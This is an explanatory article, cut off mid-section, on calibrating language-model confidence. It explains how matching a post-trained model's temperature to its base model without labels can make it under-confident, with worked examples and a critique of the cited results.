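# Under-confidence caused by aligning a language model's confidence to a reference model

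## Calibration, temperature scaling and why a base model is used as the reference

A language model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives probability 0.7 should be correct. Chat assistants tend to be over-confident, meaning that their probabilities are higher than their accuracy, and this is largely related to how developers build them. A developer first trains a *base model* to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, which is called pre-training. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example instructions and responses, people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The base model's probabilities often match its accuracy, but the probabilities of the *post-trained model* are usually too high.

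Correcting a post-trained model's calibration normally requires questions with known answers. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to do it without them, by using the base model as a *reference model* and adjusting the post-trained model's confidence to match. They found that matching the two models on every question can make the post-trained model under-confident, with probabilities below its actual accuracy. This does less harm than a confident falsehood, but it can create unnecessary work. Suppose a system passes on only the answers with confidence above 0.8 and sends the rest to a person. If the model is right 90% of the time but always reports 0.6, the system would send every answer to the person.

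### From logits to confidence

Take a question with four options, A to D. For every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) the model computes a raw score, the *logit*. To read off an answer, one keeps the four logits that belong to the letters and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the four results add up to 1. Logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. The model's answer is A, the option with the highest probability, and the model's *confidence* is that probability, 0.83.

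Free-form answers have no fixed list of options, so researchers estimate confidence in other ways. Some average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Others sample many answers to the same question and measure the share that agree in meaning, or ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these measures are not interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated percentages, or the reverse. Below, confidence means the probability of the chosen option unless stated otherwise.

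### Measuring the gap

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote down the definition that the field still uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1, the probability that an answer is correct, given that its confidence is p, equals p. No finite test can check this at every value, so one sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares averages within each bin. Here is an invented test of 100 questions in three bins:

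| Confidence bin | Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.60 | 20 | 0.45 | 11 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 30 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 50 | 0.94 | 42 | 0.84 | +0.10 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average size of the last column, with each bin weighted by its share of the questions and the signs dropped:

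ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

In the example that is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%. The *signed gap* is the same sum with the signs kept, which equals average confidence minus accuracy over the whole test. Here it is 0.77 − 0.74 = +0.03, so the model is slightly over-confident on balance. The ECE is never smaller than the size of the signed gap, and the two are equal when the model is over-confident in every bin or under-confident in every bin.

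ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it doesn't show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident. If every sign in the last column were reversed, the ECE would still be 7%, but the model would be mostly under-confident instead of mostly over-confident. A method that lowers an over-confident model's ECE from 20% to 8% may have removed most of the over-confidence, or it may have overcorrected and left the model under-confident by an average of 8 points.

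A *reliability diagram* shows whether a model is over-confident or under-confident. It plots accuracy against confidence, with one bar per bin and a diagonal line where the two are equal. A bar that stops below the diagonal means the model is over-confident in that bin, as in the table's top bin, where answers at 0.94 are right only 84% of the time. A bar that rises above the diagonal means the model is under-confident, as in the lowest bin, where answers at 0.45 are right 55% of the time. The diagram can mislead because, as Guo and colleagues note, it does not show how many answers fall in each bin, so a bar far from the line may represent only a handful of questions.

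The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can bring it close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, even though this constant confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Many papers therefore also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

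### Temperature scaling

The standard repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a model's logits by a single positive number T before the softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 from above, the effect is as follows.

| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
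| 4 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and temperatures below 1 sharpen it. As T grows, the probability of each of the four options approaches 0.25. The order of the options never changes, so temperature affects the model's confidence but not its answers or accuracy.

The usual way to choose T is to minimise the *negative log-likelihood*, the average of −ln(probability of the correct option), on a set of questions with known answers. Suppose the model produces the logits above on each of ten questions, and A is correct on six of them and B on the other four. The average loss is 0.99 at temperature 1, 0.95 at temperature 2 and 1.09 at temperature 4. Temperature 2 is the best of the three, and its confidence of 0.58 is close to the accuracy of 0.6. If A is instead correct on eight of the ten, temperature 1 is best, with a loss of 0.59 against 0.75 at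 temperature 2. The model's output is the same in both cases and only the labels differ, so a method that doesn't use labels has to get this information from another source.

Temperature scaling is crude but works well. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting a single number, and more flexible corrections mostly did no better. Guo and colleagues assumed that the labelled questions come from the same distribution as the questions the model will later face.

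One can instead fit T without labels (the correct answers), by making the model's probabilities resemble another model's. The usual measure of resemblance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and positive otherwise. If a reference model gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a post-trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.154. Dividing the post-trained model's logits by a temperature of 2 changes its probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25 and reduces the divergence to 0.006. A temperature of about 2.6 reduces it to zero.

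### What post-training does to confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's models looked miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that a simple temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated again on several evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a plot of calibration before and after post-training, which many later papers cite as the standard illustration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the reports for nine more recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outsiders therefore learn how post-training affects calibration mostly from models whose developers publish both the base and the post-trained weights.

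Two groups have measured the same model family at successive stages of post-training. Luo and colleagues used versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the research institute Ai2 had post-trained and released, and tested them on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested the fully open Olmo2-7B on free-form trivia questions from the TriviaQA set, with average token probability as the confidence. The figures are ECE:

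| Last stage of post-training | Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | Olmo2-7B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on example responses | 14.9% | 16.3% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers | 25.1% | 19.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 25.2% | 21.2% |

Preference training clearly worsens calibration further in both columns. The last stage adds no measurable error in the first column, where repeated runs vary by about one point, and adds a little in the second. How much supervised fine-tuning contributes is less settled. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared a base Mistral-7B with supervised and DPO versions of it, and found the supervised version much better calibrated than the DPO one. They expected this because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training,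 and that loss is lowest when probabilities equal true frequencies. The 14.9% and 16.3% in the table suggest that supervised fine-tuning does more harm than their result implies. Part of the difference may come from how confidence was measured, since Nakkiran and colleagues based it on the agreement among 50 sampled answers. Their argument also covers only questions like those in the training data, and example chats are not much like medical examinations.

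*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models. ECE was between 1.7% and 9.7% for the base models and between 26% and 40% for the post-trained models. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE rose from 1.8% to 26.2% after post-training, and the number of wrong answers with confidence of 0.95 or more rose from 38 to 596. The model's accuracy also fell from 55.3% to 45.6%, which would account for roughly ten points of the rise in ECE even if its confidence had not changed. The remaining fourteen or so points come from higher confidence. On multiple-choice tests, post-training more often raises accuracy, but the models still become over-confident.

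Post-trained models also usually run with a *chat template*, fixed text that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant, and this template might cause some of the over-confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effects of the weights and the template separately on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Across six models, the new weights alone raised the ECE by 13.1 points on average, and the template added another 2.7. (They counted the probabilities of all four options, while most papers count only the chosen one.) Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the problem to the weights, but their counts of near-certain errors are more mixed. Mistral-7B made 63 such errors as a base model, 1,630 after post-training with the template and 864 after post-training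 without it. For Llama-3-8B the counts were 18, 637 and 108, so removing the template eliminated about 85% of the added errors. The weights seem to cause most of the average miscalibration, while the template can have a large effect on the number of near-certain errors.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then found a reason why the format matters. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked for its confidence in that answer. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked, whether the answer was right or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points. A tendency to flatter the user would have produced higher confidence in the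 user's answers instead. A temperature fitted under one prompt format may therefore not suit another.

### Why labels are scarce

A single temperature can repair most of the miscalibration, but fitting it requires labelled data. Luo and colleagues give two reasons to avoid relying on labels. Reliable answers to medical or mathematical questions take experts' time, and temperature scaling does poorly when the labelled set is small. A third reason, probably the most important, is that the right temperature for one task does not carry over to the next. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) reports best temperatures for a single post-trained model that range from 1.25 to 3.62 across tasks. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature on one question-answering set and used it on another, the ECE was almost nine points worse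 on average than on the set it was fitted to.

The same holds for confidence that models state in words. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of assigning temperatures across 14 model-task pairs. Average ECE was 15.7% with a single temperature for all pairs and 15.5% with one per task. A separate temperature for each model on each task lowered it to 7.2%. Someone who runs several models on several tasks would therefore need a labelled set for every combination, and a new one after each model update.

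*BAS* (2026) reports that a correction fitted on labelled factual questions reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 60–90% to low single digits, and that a fairly small labelled set was enough for most of the improvement. When a few representative questions with trustworthy answers are available, labelling them is probably still better than calibrating without labels. The case for calibrating without labels is strongest when experts are expensive or the mix of questions keeps changing.

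Unlabelled questions, by contrast, accumulate as people use a model. If the model has open weights, its base version is often public too, and running it on those questions takes only computing time. If the base model's confidence is a fair estimate of accuracy, it can take the place of the labels.

### How far base models deserve the role

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why a base model should be calibrated even though it isn't explicitly trained to be. Suppose a model gives 70% to its favoured answer on a class of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability to other answers whenever the favoured one has 70% would lower the training loss. Pre-training works by making changes that lower the loss, so it is unlikely to leave out one this simple. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no change of this kind would lower its loss.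 They give partial proofs and experiments to support the further claim that pre-training does find these changes.

The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its probability will spread over the possible answers, because the correction depends on that prediction. This is plausible for a short factual question. In more than 650 evaluations, Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and that model size made little difference.

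Questions with lettered options are the other case in which base models are fairly well calibrated. The six base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and three that Luo and colleagues tested on MedMCQA had between 4.4% and 9.5%. These errors are low but well above zero, and a post-trained model that copies the reference will tend to copy them too. Calibration also depends on the question format. Kadavath and colleagues found that the model must see the options before it chooses, that a few worked examples in the prompt improve calibration, and that replacing one option with "none of the above" makes it markedly worse.

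The claim that base models are well calibrated is much weaker outside these formats. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models to state a percentage, the ECE was between 17% and 52%. Tan and colleagues had base models score the free-form answers of their post-trained counterparts. The scores differed from the accuracy of those answers by 3 to 11 points on TriviaQA and by 16 to 32 points on three other question sets. Scoring another model's answers is harder than scoring one's own, but it is closer to what a reference model has to do.

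Mathematics with written-out reasoning is the most awkward case, because there the base model is under-confident rather than over-confident. Nakkiran and colleagues found this systematically in base models that reason step by step through school-level maths problems. Over many attempts at the same problem, the most common final answer is almost always correct, but the share of attempts that give it, which is the model's confidence, is well below 100%. The same models are calibrated on the same kind of problem when they must answer immediately. A post-trained model matched to the step-by-step version would therefore be under-confident too, even if the matching worked perfectly.

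## How naive confidence alignment works and how the under-confidence shows

*Naive confidence alignment*, Luo and colleagues' name for the simplest way of matching a post-trained model to its base model, can make the post-trained model under-confident even when the base model is well calibrated. Under-confidence is expected when the reference is itself under-confident, as in step-by-step mathematics.

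### Fitting one temperature to the base model

The procedure needs both models and a set of questions, but no answers:

1. Collect unlabelled questions of the kind that the post-trained model will face.
2. Run the base model on each question and convert its logits for the options into probabilities. These are the target.
3. Run the post-trained model on the same questions and keep its logits.
4. Find the single temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the target, measured by the KL divergence averaged over all the questions.
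5. Divide the post-trained model's logits by this temperature on every later question.

Only the fitting uses the base model, so the corrected model costs no more to run than before. In symbols, Luo and colleagues choose the temperature

T* = argmin over T > 0 of (1/N) Σₓ Σᵢ pᵢ(x) · ln( pᵢ(x) / qᵢ(x, T) )

where x runs over the N questions, pᵢ(x) is the base model's probability for option i, and qᵢ(x, T) is the post-trained model's probability for the same option at temperature T.

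Naive alignment is similar to ordinary temperature scaling. Since ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ and pᵢ doesn't depend on T, minimising the formula over T is the same as minimising −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ. Ordinary temperature scaling minimises −ln q for the correct option only, whereas this sum averages −ln q over all the options, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Naive alignment therefore finds the temperature that would be best if each option were correct as often as the base model's probabilities imply.

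To see how the fit works, suppose there are two questions with two options each, and the two models agree on the preferred option for each question.

| | Base model | Post-trained model | Post-trained model at T = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on question 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Confidence on question 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.945 | 0.81 |

A temperature of 2.6 would match the first question exactly, and 2.1 would match the second. The best single temperature is about 2.2, which leaves small errors in opposite directions on the two questions.

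The formula doesn't include the post-trained model's accuracy. It uses only that model's logits and a target that comes entirely from the base model. Suppose the two questions represent a large test. If the post-trained model is right 81% of the time, a temperature of 2.2 calibrates it well on average. If post-training has raised its accuracy to 90%, the procedure still gives 2.2, because the data used for the fit are the same, and the model is under-confident by 9 points.

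The KL divergence also penalises too much confidence more heavily than too little. If the base model gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.78 for a post-trained model at 0.99 and 0.01, but only 0.08 for one at 0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary temperature scaling has the same asymmetry, but it does no harm there because the labels reflect how often the model is right. In naive alignment, a few questions on which the post-trained model is nearly certain and the base model is not can raise the temperature for all the others.

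### The demonstration on two MMLU subjects

Luo and colleagues demonstrated the problem using Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, a chat model from 01.AI, on computer security and college chemistry, two of the 57 subjects in MMLU. They prompted the model to answer with only the letter of the correct option. In their MMLU experiments, they fitted a separate temperature for each subject on its validation questions and measured calibration on its test questions with ten equal bins.

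Before correction, the model is over-confident, so its bars in a reliability diagram tend to stop below the diagonal. Its ECE averages 22.0% across the 57 subjects. After naive alignment, the bars for the two subjects rise above the diagonal. Luo and colleagues call this significant under-confidence, and diagrams in their appendix show the same problem in other models on MMLU.

The diagrams establish the direction of the error but are weaker evidence of its size, because the paper's tables omit naive alignment and the two subjects have very few questions. TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test*, a catalogue page for MMLU, lists 8 validation and 100 test questions for college chemistry, and 11 validation and 100 test questions for computer security.

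With four options, the confidence can't fall below 0.25, so the answers to 100 test questions fall into at most eight of the ten bins. If they spread evenly across those eight, each bin holds about a dozen answers. For a bin with n answers and true accuracy a, the standard error of the bar's height is √(a(1 − a)/n). The table gives this error for a true accuracy of 70%.

| Questions | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
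|---|---|---|
| 10 (one bin) | 14 points | ±28 points |
| 100 (one subject) | 4.6 points | ±9 points |
| 200 (both subjects) | 3.2 points | ±6 points |

A single bar therefore means very little. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers in a bin, each with confidence 0.65, it has a 26% chance of getting eight or more right, which would put the bar at least 15 points above the diagonal.

Several bars on the same side of the diagonal are better evidence of miscalibration than the height of any one bar, which is unreliable. If a model is calibrated, each bar is about as likely to land above the diagonal as below it, so the chance of all eight landing above is about 1 in 256. Under-confidence of more than about 9 points, averaged over a whole subject, is also hard to attribute to luck in the test questions.

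Fitting the temperature is a less visible source of noise. The temperature for college chemistry was fitted on eight questions, and an error in it moves every bar in the same direction, so agreement among the bars doesn't rule out such an error. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of classifiers trained on labels from a language model, calls 14 held-back items a small number for fitting temperatures. Luo and colleagues trace the overshoot to questions on which the two models choose different answers. If the models disagree on one question in five, a set of eight will contain no such question about 17% of the time and three or more about 20% of the time. The fitted temperature could differ a lot between these cases. The additional models in the appendix help only partly, because all models tested on a subject use the same validation questions.

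Other papers give the same warning about reliability diagrams in general. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that adding bins reduces the diagram's bias but increases its variance, because each bin contains fewer answers. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents an interactive tool for analysing probabilities, recommends drawing each bin's marker in proportion to the number of answers, or adding a confidence interval. It also notes that over-confident and under-confident answers in the same bin can cancel, so a bar can lie on the diagonal even when the answers in its bin are poorly calibrated.

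### Small tests also inflate the ECE

Noise tends to raise the ECE. The measure ignores whether confidence in each bin is too high or too low, so random deviations add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score. With 100 answers spread evenly over the eight available bins, that score averages nearly 10%.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured both the inflation and the spread by drawing 100 random subsets of each size from WinoBias, a set of 771 items for testing gender bias:

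| Items in the subset | Average ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.3% | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 25.2% | 2.6 points |
| 250 | 24.2% | 1.5 points |
| 500 | 24.0% | 0.8 points |

The last row probably makes large samples look steadier than they are, since two subsets of 500 drawn from 771 items must share many of them. Noise inflates the measured error only modestly here because the model is badly miscalibrated, so the real error in most bins is larger than the noise. The inflation matters much more for a model close to calibrated.

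When Luo and colleagues (2025) applied ordinary temperature scaling, with labels, to eleven post-trained models on MMLU, the average ECE per subject was between 8.3% and 9.7% for every model. The models range from 6 to 70 billion parameters and come from several developers. Such similar scores suggest that the measured error comes largely from the small number of test questions per subject, although fitting temperatures on so few questions must contribute too. A well-calibrated model may therefore have an ECE of 9% when measured this way, so the measure would be a poor guide to how far naive alignment overshoots on a single subject.

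### A larger test, with the direction missing

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a later measurement on far more questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues developed a method that also compares the two models' intermediate layers. To see which parts of it mattered, they tested a version called "Conf Only", which is equivalent to naive alignment because it keeps only the KL divergence between the final probabilities and applies it to all questions.

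Luo and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the base Llama-3.1-8B as the reference, and pooled the test questions from all the MMLU subjects. AIMS's *MMLU*, a page from a Stanford research group, lists 14,042 test questions. They used 30% of the questions (about 4,200) for fitting and 70% (about 9,800) for testing. With 9,800 questions, the standard error of the overall accuracy is about half a percentage point, so sampling noise is no longer a serious concern. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

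| Correction | ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8% ± 0.3 |
| Matching the base model on all questions ("Conf Only") | 10.3% ± 0.9 |
| Matching only where both models choose the same answer | 7.8% ± 0.6 |
| Temperature scaling with labels | 1.5% ± 0.5 |

Naive alignment achieved almost nothing by this measure. The improvement of half a point is smaller than the variation between runs. The last row shows that a single temperature could have removed most of the error, so the fault lies in the temperature that naive alignment chose. (The 1.5% is also far below the 8–10% from the subject-by-subject tests. Larger samples explain part of the difference, and pooling explains some of the rest, because over-confidence in one subject can cancel under-confidence in another.)

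The ECE doesn't show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident, so naive alignment may have barely changed an over-confident model, or it may have pushed the model's confidence about as far below its accuracy as it had been above. The Brier score can also fail to distinguish these cases. For example, a model that is right on 70% of questions scores 0.22 whether it always reports 0.80 or always reports 0.60. Luo and colleagues published reliability diagrams for the uncorrected model and three corrections, but not for "Conf Only".

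Under-confidence is the more likely interpretation, given the other numbers. As the temperature of an over-confident model rises from 1, its ECE normally falls to a minimum, then climbs as the model becomes under-confident. In the 2025 paper, fitting on all questions, as naive alignment does, gave Yi-1.5-9B-Chat a higher temperature than fitting only on questions where the models agreed. If the same is true of Llama, naive alignment has both the higher temperature and the higher ECE (10.3% against 7.8%), which can happen only past the minimum, where the model is under-confident. The 2.5-point gap is large compared with the variation between runs, but the inference depends on the order of the temperatures, which the 2026 paper doesn't confirm for Llama.

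Reporting one extra number, the signed gap, would have shown whether the model was over-confident or under-confident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, defines the signed gap as a separate measure alongside the ECE and the Brier score. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* also reports it, as +4.8 points for a classifier trained on 5% of the available data and +6.6 points for one trained on all of it. The positive values show that the classifier stays over-confident, even though its ECE moves up and down between 4.1% and 9.6% as the data grow.

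The uncertainty should also be quantified. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) does this by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new test set of the same size from the original questions, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the score. It repeats this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as an interval. The paper bootstraps a smoothed version of the ECE, but the same procedure would work equally well for the signed gap after naive alignment.

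### What under-confidence costs

Whether under-confidence is safe depends on how people use the model's confidence. For example, a system might either give the model's answer or refer the question to a person, with a penalty of 0 for a correct answer, 4 for a wrong answer and 1 for a referral. If the model is right with probability c, answering has an expected penalty of 4(1 − c), which is below 1 when c is above 0.75. The system should therefore answer whenever the confidence exceeds 0.75.

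Now suppose the model is right 80% of the time but reports 0.60. The system refers every question at a cost of 1, when answering would have cost 0.8 on average, so the under-confidence wastes 0.2 per question. The reverse mistake wastes more in this example. If the model reports 0.80 but is right 60% of the time, the system answers at an average cost of 1.6, which wastes 0.6 per question.

Under-confidence seems the safer error here because of the numbers chosen. In both cases, the waste per question is 4 times the distance between the model's true accuracy and the threshold of 0.75. That distance is 0.05 for the under-confident model and 0.15 for the over-confident one. If the under-confident model were right 95% of the time, it would waste 0.8 per question, more than the over-confident model's 0.6.

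An unnecessary referral wastes at most 1, the price of the referral, while an answer that is certain to be wrong wastes 3. This is a good reason to lean towards under-confidence when little is known about the model. But under-confidence doesn't necessarily waste less on a normal mix of questions. One such mix is 100 questions in three groups: 40 that the model gets right 95% of the time, 40 at 80% and 20 at 50%.

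| Model | Confidence reported for the three groups | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 | 80 | 87.5% | 60 |
| Over-confident | 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Mildly under-confident | 0.85, 0.65, 0.40 | 40 | 95% | 68 |
| Strongly under-confident | 0.70, 0.55, 0.35 | 0 | – | 100 |

Mild under-confidence does less damage here than over-confidence, but strong under-confidence does the most, because the system refers every question and never uses the model's answers. If a wrong answer costs 10 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 0.90 and the over-confident model becomes the worse of the two extremes, costing 120 while the strongly under-confident one still costs 100. Under-confidence is therefore the safer error when mistakes are very expensive compared with referrals, but it can be the worse one when people's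 time is the main expense. The referral cost also assumes that somebody is available to take the question and will usually answer it correctly.

The table also shows why a common test of calibration methods can miss under-confidence. The test accepts answers above a confidence threshold and measures their accuracy. Luo and colleagues applied it to their repaired method, which fits the temperature on agreement examples only, and on MedMCQA accuracy improved at every threshold they tried. But under-confidence also improves this accuracy, because fewer answers pass the threshold and those that do are the ones the model is surest of. In the example, the mildly under-confident model has the highest accuracy on accepted answers, 95%, but it answers half as many questions as the calibrated model and costs more. Accuracy on accepted answers should therefore be reported with the number of answers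 accepted.

A user who knew that a model was under-confident could lower the threshold. This works because changing the temperature mostly preserves the ranking of questions by confidence, and preserves it exactly when there are two options. For the strongly under-confident model in the table, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.50 would restore the calibrated model's decisions and its cost of 60. But finding that threshold requires questions with known answers, and naive alignment is meant for situations where there are none.

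## First cause: the reference reports its own accuracy, not the other model's

A calibrated base model's confidence matches its own accuracy. Post-training usually makes a model more accurate, so a post-trained model that copies the base model's confidence has higher accuracy than confidence.

### The accuracy gap

Let a_base and a_post be the accuracies of the two models on the same questions. The size of the under-confidence follows in three steps.

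1. The base model is calibrated at every level of confidence, so its average confidence equals its accuracy, a_base.
2. The post-trained model copies this confidence on every question, so its average confidence is also a_base.
3. Subtracting the post-trained model's accuracy gives its signed gap:

signed gap = a_base − a_post

Every point of accuracy gained in post-training therefore becomes a point of under-confidence. The assumption in the second step is stronger than necessary, because the result holds whenever the two models have the same average confidence, even if they differ on individual questions.

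The two models can differ in accuracy only because of disagreement examples. Where they choose the same answer, they are right or wrong together. If d_base and d_post are their accuracies on the disagreement examples, and π is the disagreement rate, then

signed gap = π · (d_base − d_post)

A high disagreement rate is not enough to cause under-confidence. Two models could disagree on half of all questions but be equally accurate on that half, so the gap would be zero. The disagreement rate, which can be measured without labels, sets an upper limit on the gap, but the limit is loose. In *SupportCal*, a later method for calibration without labels, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a median disagreement rate of 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. These rates would allow under-confidence of up to 29 and 47 percentage points, far more than post-training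 usually adds to accuracy.

Copying the base model's confidence seems reasonable because two calibrated forecasts of the same event must have the same average. *Calibration without Ground Truth* illustrates this with two models that predict whether an investment will double in value. One always gives a probability of 50%. The other gives 10% half the time and 70% the other half, which averages 40%. They can't both be calibrated, because the investment doubles at only one rate.

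However, a language model's confidence is the probability that its own answer is right. On disagreement examples, the base model and the post-trained model give different answers, so their confidences concern different events. If the two models differ in accuracy, they can both be calibrated only if their average confidences differ too.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two options each, and the base model's confidence is 0.70 on every question. The post-trained model copies this confidence but keeps its own answers.

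| | Questions | Base model right | Post-trained model right | Confidence of both | Post-trained model's signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 700 | 580 (82.9%) | 580 (82.9%) | 0.70 | −12.9 points |
| Models disagree | 300 | 120 (40%) | 180 (60%) | 0.70 | +10 points |
| All questions | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 760 (76%) | 0.70 | −6 points |

The base model is perfectly calibrated, since its confidence is always 0.70 and it is right 70% of the time. The post-trained model is right 76% of the time, so it is under-confident by 6 points. The formula with the disagreement rate gives the same result: 0.3 × (0.40 − 0.60) = −0.06.

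The base model is calibrated on the whole test but not on either group of questions. It is under-confident by 12.9 points where the models agree and over-confident by 30 points where they disagree. The errors cancel because the first group is larger (0.7 × 12.9 and 0.3 × 30 are both about 9).

This is consistent with the definition of calibration. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy across all the questions on which it has that confidence, but not necessarily on a subset chosen using other information. Here, that information is whether the post-trained model gives the same answer. When a more accurate model agrees with the base model, the base model's answer is more likely to be right than its confidence of 0.70 suggests, and when the two disagree, it is less likely to be right.

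With two options, the base model must be over-confident on disagreement examples whenever post-training improves accuracy. Exactly one of the two models is right on each of these examples, so if post-training improves accuracy, the base model is right on fewer than half of them. But its confidence in its preferred option is always at least 0.5. With four options, the base model need not be over-confident, because its confidence can be as low as 0.25 and both models can be wrong. For example, the base model could have a confidence of 0.40 on the disagreement examples and be right on 40% of them, while the post-trained model is right on 50%.

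A calibrated base model and a more accurate post-trained model are enough to produce under-confidence on average, but they don't determine which questions it falls on. The usual explanation, given in the abstract of Luo and colleagues' 2025 paper, is that the base model's confidence underestimates the post-trained model's accuracy on questions where the two models disagree. This is true in the four-option case, where the confidence is 0.40 and the post-trained model is right 50% of the time. It is false in the table, where the confidence on those questions is 0.70 and the post-trained model is right 60% of the time. All of the under-confidence in the table is on questions where the models agree.

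### Proposition 3.2

Luo and colleagues present a similar result as Proposition 3.2 of the 2025 paper. They assume that the base model has an ECE of zero and that the post-trained model is perfectly aligned with it. The preprint then gives the post-trained model's ECE as

ECE = π · | E[ 1(base model right) − 1(post-trained model right) ] |

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over all unlabelled questions. That average is already the full accuracy difference, a_base − a_post, so multiplying it by π counts the disagreement rate twice. In the worked example, the formula gives 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points instead of 6. Averaging over only the disagreement examples, or removing π, would correct it. The mistake is probably a slip in notation. Luo and colleagues' explanation in words agrees with the accuracy gap derived above. They say that post-training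 typically improves accuracy, so the base model's confidence is too low for the post-trained model.

The proof also departs from the usual ECE. Luo and colleagues write the ECE as the average of confidence minus correctness, with no absolute values, which is the signed gap. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed gap but add up in the usual ECE, so the usual ECE is never smaller than the size of the signed gap. The accuracy difference is therefore a lower limit on the usual ECE.

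ECE is higher than the size of the signed gap when post-training helps on some questions and hurts on others. Suppose the base model has a confidence of 0.60 on half of the questions and 0.90 on the other half, and is calibrated on both. Post-training raises accuracy on the first half from 60% to 74% and lowers it on the second from 90% to 86%. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, so a post-trained model that copies the base model's confidence has a signed gap of −5 points. Its ECE is 9 points, the average of 14 and 4, because it is under-confident on the first half and over-confident on the second.

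### When the base model is miscalibrated or the more accurate of the two

If the base model isn't calibrated, the post-trained model inherits its error:

signed gap = base model's own signed gap + (a_base − a_post)

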